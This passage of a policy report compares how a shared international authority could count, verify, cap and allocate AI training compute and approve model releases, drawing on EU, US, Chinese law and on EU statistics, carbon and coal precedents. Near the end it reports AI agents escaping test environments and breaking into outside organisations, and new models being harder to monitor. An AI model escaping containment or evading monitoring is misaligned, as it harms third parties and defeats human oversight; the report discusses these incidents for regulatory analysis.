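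California and New York name reinforcement learning but give no comparable list, so the invented model's classification could depend on how a regulator counts it. Reinforcement learning uses compute both to generate attempts and to update the weights. Suppose that generating attempts took 2 × 10^25 of the 3 × 10^25 FLOP the model used for reinforcement learning. A regulator who counts both parts gets a total of 1.09 × 10^26 FLOP for the model, while one who counts only the updates gets 8.9 × 10^25 and would not classify it as a frontier model. The American laws also count integer operations, whereas the AI Act defines its unit by floating-point numbers, so a developer could lower its European total without doing less computation by moving part of its training to integer arithmetic.

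The Commission also allows a margin of error, asking for an estimate that is accurate, in the developer's best judgement, to within 30 per cent. This does little harm in Europe, where this model is far above the threshold. But if a common authority combined the same tolerance with a threshold of 10^26, the true figure behind a reported 1.1 × 10^26 could be anywhere from 7.7 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26, and the authority could not tell whether the model was above the threshold.

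Members of a common authority would therefore need identical rules on which operations count and whose total they count towards. They could let developers choose how to measure, as the Commission does, if the methods agree closely enough near the threshold. Thresholds could differ where they only trigger reports, because anyone can compare one accurate total with several thresholds. Countries would be better off sharing counting rules than sharing a threshold, although a shared threshold would look more harmonised. These conclusions are inferences from the texts, since no government has yet published a conversion between the European and American counts.

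### Why a fixed number goes out of date

Training compute has become a poorer proxy for what a model can do. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that nearly every frontier AI law in force or in draft assumed that bigger pre-training runs were the main route to better models. He thought pre-training might be reaching its limits, which others disputed at the time. His legal point holds either way, provided developers have other routes to the same capabilities.

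A model may give much better answers if it uses more compute at inference. Our invented model uses about 8 × 10^11 FLOP per token when it answers, so a reply that takes 10,000 tokens of reasoning uses a hundred times as much compute as one that takes 100. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a large one's answers. If the large model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train and the small one 4 × 10^24, the small one would stay below every threshold in the table unless the compute used to generate the answers pushed it over. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given capability. If they halved it every year (an invented rate), a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 1.25 × 10^25 in three years.

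*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists four ways that Pistillo and Villalobos had identified to get round a compute threshold: fine-tuning, reusing a larger model, expanding a small model after its first training, and shifting compute from training to inference. The Commission's counting rules include fine-tuning by the same developer and weights carried over from an earlier model, which also covers most expansion. They cover distillation only in part and do not cover inference compute. The California Legislature seems to have recognised the difficulty, since it accepted in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

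A fixed compute threshold also becomes too broad as it covers more and more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected the total compute for AI, assumed a share for training released models, and divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

| Threshold | Models above it in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90 per cent interval |
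|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

These forecasts cover models released worldwide, not all of which would be subject to European or American law. The data set includes only notable models, so the medians are more likely to be too low than too high. The forecast is also eighteen months old and uses data from before large-scale reinforcement learning, which could push more models over either threshold where the law counts that compute. Even so, an office that can examine 30 models closely would probably struggle with 165, and would spend much of its time on models no longer close to the frontier.

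Kumar and Manning found that a moving threshold would keep the authority's workload steady. If the rule covered every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, the median forecast was 14 to 16 new models a year. But the authority would have to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may prefer to hide. A company's model could also fall outside the rules because a competitor had trained a larger one, even though the first model was just as dangerous as before. A moving threshold suits an authority that wants to watch the leading developers, while a fixed one makes more sense if the danger begins at a particular level of capability.

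### Who should be able to change it

The Commission can change the European threshold by a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it regularly, and notes that the Act contains no formula for updating the threshold. South Korea's government can amend its decree. In California a state department reviews the definitions each year, but only the legislature can change them.

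If each member of a common authority kept its own procedure for changing the threshold, a threshold that began the same everywhere would soon differ, since some governments could act in months and others would need a new statute. The European method seems the best model. The founding agreement would fix the threshold's purpose and the counting rules, a technical body would set the number, and members would have a limited time to object before a change took effect for all of them on the same day. The body should also have the Commission's power to apply the rules to a particular model below the threshold, because distillation will produce models that no sensible threshold would catch. A government might fear that the body would lower the threshold until it covered ordinary commercial models. Setting a minimum in the agreement that could be lowered only by a new vote would address most of that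 concern.

### Who checks the figure

At present the figure comes from the developer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical means of confirming it. The EU has since gained some legal means of checking it. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that from 2 August 2026 the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. It can also demand documents, so it could ask to see how a developer reached its estimate. But documents supplied by the developer are a weak check on its own estimate, so outside evidence would help.

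The same assessment, from April 2026, graded the possible sources of such evidence by how close they are to use.

| Way of checking | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' records | Chips and hours used by each customer | Usable now |
| Inspection on site | Whether the declared chips are there | Usable now |
| Power monitoring | That a large site is running, though not what it runs | Usable now for rough detection |
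| Chip registry | Who holds which chips | Near-term |
| Timing signals to a chip | Roughly where the chip is | Near-term |
| Meter on the chip | How many operations it performed | Needs research |
| Cryptographic proof of training | That a certain run produced a certain model | Needs research |

Cloud providers' records are the most promising way to count compute for now. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, point out that providers already keep data on customers' chip use for billing, and that these data can probably show how much compute a job used and whether it was a training run. The records can't show what data the model was trained on or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Companies that own their data centres would be reporting on themselves. A customer could also split a run among several providers, so somebody has to combine their records.

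Software can also recognise training from patterns of power and network use. It was 95 per cent accurate across ten kinds of model in one set of tests, but nobody was trying to evade detection. A chip registry is more feasible than it sounds because fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips in 2023. Secure meters on the chip are much further off. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations to help find faults, but its owner can access the counters through the chip's own software. Leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop a secure version, which would take another four years to spread widely enough. A common authority founded now would therefore have no secure meters to use until about 2032 at the earliest.

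Even with better measurement, regulators would still have to decide which compute counts. Suppose the cloud provider's records show that the invented model used its 20,000 chips for 150 days, not the reported 116. The extra 34 days would add about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP and bring the total to just over 10^26. The developer says those days were spent on failed experiments, which the Commission's rules exclude, but they would count if they were spent on reinforcement learning. The cloud bill would be the same either way, so an auditor could settle the matter only by reading the developer's own logs.

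### What happened to Greece's deficit figures

The euro area had a similar problem with government accounts. Its members calculated their deficits under common accounting rules and had agreed to limit those deficits, so the results mattered. Each country compiled its own figures and sent them to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, which could ask questions and publish its doubts but could not inspect a government's books.

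Greece joined the euro in 2001 after reporting a 1999 deficit of less than 2 per cent of GDP, which was under the limit. In 2004 a new Greek government and Eurostat reviewed the accounts and found that earlier figures had left out much military spending and overstated the surpluses of social security funds. The corrected 1999 deficit was 3.4 per cent, which was over the limit. The Commission asked for stronger powers to audit national accounts. The member governments refused, but allowed Eurostat more visits to discuss methods.

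In spring 2009 Greece forecast a deficit of 3.7 per cent of GDP for that year. In October, just after an election, the new government put it at 12.5 per cent. The figure rose to 13.6 per cent in April 2010 and 15.4 per cent that November. The first figure was only a forecast, so a deep recession and heavy spending explain part of the increase. The revisions for 2008 are better evidence of unreliable reporting, because that year was already over. The 2008 figure rose from 5.0 per cent to 7.7 in October 2009 and later to 9.4. In a January 2010 report, the European Commission blamed poor methods, confused responsibilities among Greek agencies and, in some cases, deliberate misreporting.

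Lenders stopped trusting Greece, and in May 2010 it needed a rescue from other euro countries and the International Monetary Fund. In July the governments gave Eurostat much of what they had refused it five years earlier. Where it finds serious problems with a country's data, it can now send in experts, who have a right to see the accounts of central and local government and of social security funds, and the underlying records. Eurostat used this access in Greece to move several loss-making public companies into the government's accounts and to correct the treatment of currency deals that had made the debt look smaller. When it had asked about such deals in 2008, Greek officials had said there were none. Since 2011 the EU has also been able to fine a euro country up to 0.2 per cent of GDP for misreporting, and in 2015 it fined Spain about €19 million over health spending in Valencia.

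Most countries other than Greece sent in reasonable figures under the same weak checks, so common definitions do not always fail without common audit. They failed where a government had the most to lose from an accurate figure, and a common authority exists to handle such cases. A developer is in a similar position if its model is counted at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP and another 2 per cent would bring new duties, and so is a government that wants to keep that developer.

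Audits do not protect the people who produce honest figures, either. Andreas Georgiou took over Greece's statistical office in 2010 and compiled the 15.4 per cent deficit figure, which Eurostat accepted. Greek prosecutors accused him of inflating the deficit, and in 2017 a court convicted him of sending the figures to Eurostat without his board's approval. An official who reports that a national AI champion has crossed a compute threshold might also need protection from outside the country.

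The comparison is weakest on timing. Eurostat could correct Greece's accounts years later, and although the delay was very costly, the corrected figures still helped decide what Greece had to do next. If a model's weights are already public when an auditor finds that it was over the threshold, the correction comes too late to stop anyone using them. Auditors of compute would therefore need to see training logs during the run, earlier than Eurostat has ever seen a government's books.

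## Limiting and allocating compute across borders

An authority that can count compute can also try to limit it or allocate it among countries. No international body has either power today. Governments instead require sellers to get export licences for certain goods. American licences matter most because American firms design most of the advanced AI chips, and the factories that make these chips, mainly in Taiwan, depend on American technology.

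### American chip licences in late 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, grants the licences. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exporters of advanced AI chips already needed one before this autumn to ship to about 40 countries. They also needed one to supply a company headquartered in China, Macau or another restricted country, wherever the chips were going. But Chinese companies could apparently still rent the use of chips they could not buy. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips, while data centres in the region sold computing time to customers in China.

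The Bureau of Industry and Security responded with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters need a licence to send chips to any data centre in the world that supplies significant compute to companies from the restricted countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed (in trillions of operations per second) multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 has 15,824 units, so the requirement begins at about 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Operators who already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence, and the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips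 installed abroad years ago also need one if their owner starts using them to serve these customers.

The same rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries that need licences, with an exception for American-owned companies there. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, where only certain pre-approved companies are exempt. It notes that a chip designer from Taiwan can qualify for easier treatment, while one from Israel can do so only if it already has separate approval.

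In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips. One condition works like a quota by capping a seller's shipments of a product to China at half of what it ships to customers in the United States.

None of this requires other countries to change their laws. The United States can limit compute in Malaysia because data centre operators there want American chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter licensing. But one government sets this policy, and it changes quickly, without a vote by the countries that buy the chips. The previous administration issued a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January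 2025. Its successor announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and formally abolished it this November.

### Europe's common list and national licences

The European Union has gone further in sharing law, but its member governments still make most licensing decisions separately. A 2021 regulation contains one list of dual-use goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses, and exporters in all 27 countries need a licence to send them outside the EU. For most sales, the exporter applies to its own government.

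Suppose a French firm and a Czech firm each want to sell the same AI servers to the same buyer in the Gulf. France could refuse and the Czech Republic could approve. If France had refused an essentially identical sale in the past three years, the Czech authorities would have to consult it before approving, but they could still go ahead if they explained why. Most listed goods move freely inside the EU, so the servers could travel from France to a Czech reseller without a licence. Governments also differ in how many officials they employ to check buyers and in how they penalise exporters who lie.

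The common list has gaps that individual countries fill. In 2023 the Netherlands began to require its own licences for some of ASML's less advanced chip-printing machines, which the list did not cover. Other members had no such rule, but this mattered little because ASML is Dutch and nobody else in Europe makes the machines. The same approach would fail for servers, which firms in every member country can resell. In 2025 the Commission added several advanced chip technologies to the list, which closed part of the gap but left licensing decisions with national governments.

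A shared list with separate licences would be enough for a common authority to record sales. It would not stop a particular buyer from getting chips, because the buyer needs only one approval out of 27, and it could not limit the total number sold, because the list contains no quantities.

### Chips in exchange for regulation

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would use export licences to reward countries for regulating AI well, in four stages. First, exporting countries would give each state-of-the-art AI chip an identity number and keep a register of its owners. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start the register. In the second stage, suppliers would document every transfer, and auditors would make random checks. In the third, chips would need built-in security features, such as a way to confirm their location. In the fourth,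 exporters would refuse large quantities of chips to any country whose AI rules an international agency had not found compliant.

Exporting countries would need nearly identical laws. They would have to restrict the same chips and refuse the same buyers, because a refused buyer could otherwise go to another exporter. There are few such countries, and Belfield thinks the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would be enough. Importing countries would need only equivalent rules, which the agency would check against common safeguards, so Brazil could regulate its developers through a new regulator and India through an existing ministry. The agreement would also discourage what Belfield calls compute havens, countries that attract developers with lax rules, because they would find it hard to stay attractive without new chips.

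Belfield concedes that the scheme would encourage smuggling and home-grown chip industries, and that countries without certificates might resent it as many resent the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The scheme would also let a compliant country buy as many chips as it could pay for, so it would restrict which countries may take part in frontier AI without limiting the total amount of it.

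The threat of refusal depends on chips going out of date. Belfield argues that countries cannot escape it by stockpiling, because each generation of chips falls behind within months or years. This is convincing for a country that wants to keep up with the leaders, but less so if the purpose is to stop anyone from reaching a fixed level of danger, since old chips can still reach it, only more slowly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* similarly argues that risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the world's stock.

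### Fixed limits on training and on chips

That draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that thinks that AI much more capable than people would probably cause human extinction. The treaty would limit both training and the number of chips anyone may keep together without monitoring.

| What a developer or owner wants to do | Rule in the draft treaty |
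|---|---|
| Train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Train an existing model further with more than 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Train with more than 10^22 FLOP but stay below these limits | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Keep chips equal to more than 16 H100s together | Only in a declared facility, under monitoring |

These limits are very low. The ban on new models begins at a tenth of the compute that brings a model under the EU's systemic-risk rules, and it would have blocked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Existing models have a separate limit because the weights of many of them are already public, but governments can still try to prevent large improvements to them.

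The chip limit makes the training limits enforceable. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. At the 40 per cent of full speed assumed in the earlier H100 example, the larger run would take five years. Someone with a small, hidden cluster could therefore break the treaty only very slowly. The American licence threshold of about 760 H100s is some 47 times as high, and a cluster of that size at full speed could perform 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks. That threshold suits a policy meant to keep Chinese companies behind American ones, but it would be far too loose for this treaty.

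Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would find its larger clusters, bring them into declared facilities and register every chip in them. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A technical body would run the system under an Executive Council, which at first would consist of the United States and China. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions.

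This design requires much more of members' law to be identical than Belfield's does. Every member country must outlaw a cluster of 17 H100s outside a declared site, count FLOP in the same way, and restrict the same AI research. The draft relies on an estimate that better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the same limit would soon allow much more capable models than it did at signing. The head of the technical body could therefore tighten a threshold for 30 days in an emergency, and members' laws would have to let the change take effect immediately.

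Countries could still gather chips in different ways, and the chips could stay in private hands. The draft suggests that the US government might have to use its constitutional power to take property and pay compensation. Other countries could require registration by statute or buy the small clusters from their owners.

### Tradable permits and the European carbon market

A cap can treat developers differently. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes tradable permits for training compute. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, then limit the total compute for them in a given period. Developers would need permits for the compute they used, but those whose safeguards were rated better by independent evaluators would need fewer for the same run. Random audits and rising penalties would deter cheating. Money from auctioning the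 permits could pay for auditors and testing in poorer countries.

Members of such a scheme would need one unit of compute, one cap and compatible registers, since a permit from one country could be used in another. They would also need similar evaluation standards. Suppose the permits cover 10^27 FLOP, and a developer with excellent safeguards needs only half the usual number. If every developer earned that discount, they could together use 2 × 10^27 FLOP. The discount is meant to reward safety, but lenient evaluators can enlarge the total by granting it too easily. Christoph suggests that countries recognise one another's audits, which would save developers money but invite regulatory arbitrage, so equivalence would be safer than automatic recognition.

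Christoph takes the idea from the EU carbon market, which began in 2005 and which he considers imperfect at first but successful later. Its early years are especially useful here because national governments had so much discretion. For the period from 2005 to 2007, each government wrote a national allocation plan, in which it set how many tonnes of carbon dioxide the country's power stations and factories could emit and divided the permits among them. The Commission checked the plans against common criteria, but there was no single European cap, so the total was the sum of the approved plans.

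Every government had a reason to be generous with permits, because a strict plan raised costs for its own companies while the benefit of lower emissions went to everyone. Governments also lacked good emissions records and relied heavily on figures from the companies. In April 2006 permits cost about €30 a tonne. Then the first audited figures showed that companies had emitted less in 2005 than their permits allowed, and the price halved within weeks. Because companies could not carry spare permits over into the next period, a permit was worth only a few cents by the end of 2007. The plans had clearly demanded very little, although some of the surplus probably came from real cuts in emissions.

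The Commission was stricter about the plans for 2008 to 2012 and cut them by about a tenth overall. Poland had asked for 284.6 million tonnes a year and got 208.5 million. Poland and Estonia sued and won in 2009, because the law allowed the Commission to reject a plan but not to replace a government's figures with its own. The Commission lost its appeal in 2012, when the period was nearly over.

Since 2013 the whole EU has had one cap, which falls every year, and common rules on which industries get free permits. Governments still keep most of the auction revenue. The single cap stopped them from competing to be generous with permits, but the price stayed too low, below €10 for most of the next five years, because the recession after 2008 had left about two billion spare permits. The price recovered only after the EU agreed on a mechanism to withdraw surplus permits. According to Christoph,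 emissions under the scheme have fallen by roughly 47 per cent.

Governments would face the same temptation under a compute cap. If members wanted to limit high-stakes training to a total of 10^27 FLOP a year and each government gave its own developers a tenth more than their share, the permits would cover 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, even though each government could truthfully call its own addition small. The carbon market's history suggests that members can differ in how they spend the revenue and perhaps in how they distribute permits at home, but not in how they set the total. Even with a common total, a government could give its whole share to one national company, so a scheme meant to prevent very large training runs would also need a common limit on the size of each run.

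### A common pool of compute and the Coal and Steel Community

A 2026 proposal for an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would replace national control of most frontier compute with a common pool. It borrows part of its structure from the European Coal and Steel Community. The organisation would first gather most of the world's frontier compute into a few secure sites, starting with existing data centres. It would then develop advanced AI there under close monitoring, and AI research above a set compute limit would be illegal elsewhere. Member countries would get access to the resulting models for approved uses. As conditions became safer, they would regain control of more of the compute needed to run those models, under quotas that could reflect population and need.

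A strong executive would manage all this, but member governments could stop it. A minority of them, about 30 per cent in the proposal's example, could switch off dangerous computing even if the organisation disagreed. As a last resort, a country could attack a data centre, so the sites would be far from cities. The proposal presents the option to attack as a safeguard against an organisation that has become too powerful, though it would also give members a reason to keep weapons aimed at one another's infrastructure.

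Pooling compute needs less harmonisation of training law than the other designs, because the organisation would do the training itself. Members would need an identical ban on large-scale work outside the organisation, a common legal basis for handing over control of their chips, and one formula for dividing access. They could keep different laws on most other AI matters, but they would give up far more control than under a shared licensing system.

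The Coal and Steel Community had some comparable powers. If demand collapsed, its High Authority could declare a "manifest crisis" and set production quotas, but only with the consent of the Council of member governments, so a deadlock there could prevent action. In a serious shortage, the Council could allocate coal and steel by unanimous vote. If the governments could not agree, the High Authority would divide the supplies among the countries itself, and each government would distribute its national share.

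The difference mattered in 1959, when cheap oil and American coal had left large stocks of unsold coal at European mines and the High Authority asked for production quotas and limits on imports. The Council refused in May, with France, West Germany and Italy opposed. Italy had few mines and liked cheap imports, while the French and West German governments preferred to deal with their own mines themselves. Governments then used national measures, and the High Authority partly closed off the Belgian coal market from the others. The High Authority had the same legal power in all six countries but could not use it without the largest members' consent.

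Under the 30 per cent rule in the compute proposal, the three smaller members could have imposed a restriction on the three largest. That would have broken the deadlock, but France and West Germany might not have stayed in a community that worked this way. In theory, a low voting threshold lets an authority act faster, but it also gives the most powerful members more reason to leave.

By 1980 the Commission had taken over the High Authority's powers, and steel companies in most member countries were losing money. In October the Council consented to steel quotas, after West Germany obtained exceptions. The Commission set quotas for individual companies, not countries, and normally fined companies 75 units of the European currency of the time for every tonne over their limit. The system lasted until 1988.

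Quotas alone could not solve the problem, because governments were paying to keep loss-making steelworks open. The Commission therefore enforced a common code on subsidies. Governments could support only steelmakers that closed some of their capacity, and most aid had to end after 1985. A compute authority might face a similar problem. If governments paid for data centres larger than their quotas justified, they would have idle chips to cite as a reason for raising the quotas at the next negotiation. Members might need common rules on subsidies for data centres, even though subsidies are not an AI safety matter.

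### Euratom's Supply Agency

The nearest European equivalent to a central buyer of chips is the Supply Agency of Euratom, the atomic energy community founded in 1957 by the same six countries, which expected uranium to be scarce and wanted every user to have equal access. The treaty gave the Agency a right of option, meaning the first claim on nuclear materials produced in the member countries, and the exclusive right to sign supply contracts for materials from inside or outside the Community. On paper, these rights meant that no European power company could buy uranium for itself.

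The expected scarcity did not arrive, and the Agency has largely left its right of option unused. Since 1960 it has let buyers and sellers negotiate their own contracts and submit them for its signature. France made some deals without the Agency in the 1960s, arguing that this part of the treaty had lapsed, but the Court of Justice rejected that argument in 1971. The power to withhold a signature has occasionally mattered since then. In the 1990s, to keep Europe from depending too heavily on cheap uranium from the former Soviet Union, the Agency approved one German power company's contract only on condition that the uranium came from elsewhere, and the company sued unsuccessfully.

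Euratom allowed countries and companies a great deal of freedom because there was enough uranium for everyone. A compute authority could likewise require its signature on every large purchase of chips. It would then have a record of every lawful one and could refuse the few that worried it, while companies went on choosing their suppliers and prices. But Euratom is weak evidence that this arrangement would survive a shortage, because its Supply Agency never had to tell one country that another would get the uranium it wanted. Making such decisions about AI chips might be the main part of a compute authority's job.

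### Where the comparison with chips breaks down

An authority over compute would need to settle appeals in weeks, or its provisional decisions would in practice be final. Chips lose value quickly and unused computing time can't be recovered, so a company that wins an appeal after two years may get back chips it no longer wants. By contrast, uranium and coal stay useful in storage, and the carbon permits that Poland disputed from 2007 to 2012 still had some value at the end.

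A compute cap would also have to fall much faster than the carbon cap, which at first shrank by about 1.7 per cent a year. If algorithms kept improving threefold every year, the cap would have to fall by two-thirds annually to hold the capability of the largest permitted model steady. Governments that took years to agree on the carbon cap are unlikely to renegotiate a compute cap every year, which is another reason to let a technical body or a formula set the figure. National discretion over the total would do more damage than it did for carbon, because one generous round of allocation could undo a year of restraint.

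Military use is the other large difference. Coal and steel were also materials of war, and the Community's founders hoped pooling them would make another war between France and Germany impossible. But the Community's quotas did not decide which country had the stronger army, and by 1959 its members were allies in NATO. Euratom avoided the problem by excluding defence. Its inspectors have no access to materials set aside for military purposes, and in 2005 the Court of Justice confirmed that the Euratom treaty does not apply to military installations.

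A compute authority could hardly exempt military data centres. Military reactors and bombs are separate from civilian power stations, but an army can train a model on the same chips that a bank uses, so any member could move a forbidden training run into an exempt site. The draft treaty therefore requires countries to declare every cluster above its limit. The United States and China seem unlikely to accept quotas on those terms. Under a milder arrangement, governments would declare how many chips their armed forces hold and subtract them from the national share, but inspectors would not see what the chips compute. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted something similar in 1991, when they confidentially exchanged the locations of their strategic weapons. Declaring military chips in this way would limit the size of a secret military project, but not its purpose.

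## Approving a model's release for every member at once

Even under a compute cap, someone has to decide whether a finished model is safe enough to release. A common authority's decision would have to take effect in every member country on the same day. Governments currently have much less power over releases than this, and most of what they have applies only after a model is released.

### Who can stop a release today

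| Jurisdiction | What a developer does before release | Who can stop the release | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Tests the model and reduces serious risks | Nobody has to approve it, but the Commission can seek a restriction or recall | The developer's documents and the Commission's own tests |
| California | Publishes a report | No state official | None needed |
| US federal government | Nothing compulsory; may offer early access | Nobody under the executive order; the Commerce Department through export controls | Government assessments, partly classified |
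| China | Completes a security assessment and files with the regulator, if the service could influence the public | The internet regulator, by not accepting the filing | Mostly the model's answers to test questions |

Most large developers meet their duties under the EU's AI Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments that companies can use to show compliance. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter decides in advance how much risk it will accept, tests the model against that standard and reports the results to the AI Office around the time of release. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety chapter. Meta did not sign any of the Code, so it has to show compliance another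 way. Because each signatory writes its own standard, one company can release a model that another would have withheld without either breaching the Code.

California's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it publishes false statements about its risks or breaks its own safety framework, but no official reviews a model before its release. New York's legislature went further in 2025 by passing a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law no longer includes that ban.

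The federal process is voluntary. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models". According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, officials had until 1 August to design a framework under which a developer may ask whether its model qualifies and may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a clause saying that these provisions must not be read as creating mandatory licensing. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that the order sets no standard for designating a model and that the record is classified, so a developer can do little to challenge the result. Davis Wright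 Tremaine (2026), another law firm, describes agreements, already in place before the order, under which a federal centre tests major developers' models for cyber, biological and chemical risks before release.

China comes closest to requiring approval, but the evidence it requires is mostly about the content of a model's answers. Under technical requirements from 2024, a provider must keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions and test the model on at least 1,000 of them. At least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of questions it should refuse. Most of the risks listed in the requirements concern content, such as incitement against the state or discrimination. The rules apply to services for the public in China, so they don't obviously cover a company that only posts its weights on a foreign website.

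China's assessment and an American cyber assessment measure such different things that neither government could use the other's result to decide whether to approve a release. The two American assessments differ almost as much from each other, since the federal one is secret and the Californian one is a document the developer writes about itself.

### One authority for 27 countries

The EU's AI Office is the only operating body with authority over frontier models in many countries. Under Article 88 of the AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Supervision, investigation, enforcement and monitoring*, the Commission has exclusive powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and must entrust this work to the AI Office. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) also says the Office has sole authority over these rules. A Polish or French regulator can supervise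 many of the products that companies build on a model, but it cannot enforce the model developer's duties.

National authorities can ask the Office to use its powers, and companies that build products on a model can complain to it. A scientific panel of independent experts can also issue a formal alert by simple majority, after which the Office has two weeks to decide whether to act, according to the Future of Life Institute. The Act covers any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. An open-source licence exempts a developer from some duties unless the model poses a systemic risk.

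The European Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or through outside experts, and ask for changes. Its strongest power is to request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, under Article 93 of the EU AI Act. The conditions for this are loose, since the request need only be "necessary and appropriate", whereas the Commission can ask for measures to reduce a risk only after its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk". The Commission can first hold a structured dialogue with the developer, and if the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the case.

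The Commission can only make a request, because it cannot switch a model off itself. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, which would be €900 million for a company with a turnover of €30 billion. The developer has a right to see the preliminary findings and reply before it is fined, and the Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The threat of a fine gives a large company with European customers good reason to obey, but not a group that publishes weights from outside Europe and earns nothing in Europe.

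### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The European Commission has chosen to start gently, and its guidance calls technical dialogue with developers the "first tool of choice". AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports 38 additional hires for the AI Office and a channel for whistleblowers.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of requests covered security, outside testing and monitoring of models in use. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data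 and had not joined the informal dialogues.

By then the Office had a much harder case. In July an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into three outside organisations during tests. Both companies told the Commission before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Euronews, cited in Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In November it asked further questions about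 the number of incidents, any effects in the EU, changes to the companies' safety practices, and reports that new models are harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, relaying Bloomberg, reports that the Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January. A spokesperson quoted in the article said the Commission had so far sent only requests for information and was assessing the answers. Nobody yet knows how a developer would react to a recall.

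It is also unsettled whether the Act covers these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) discusses whether it applies to models that escape during testing. Some lawyers think it does not, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. The opposing argument is that a company that lets a test model attack outsiders has failed to assess its risks properly. A court may have to decide. The dispute is about where release begins, which the EU has left open even though all 27 countries use one text.

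Speed is another weakness. Under draft procedural rules described in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), the Commission would have five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. This timetable is reasonable for punishing a company but far too slow for deciding whether a model should be released next month.

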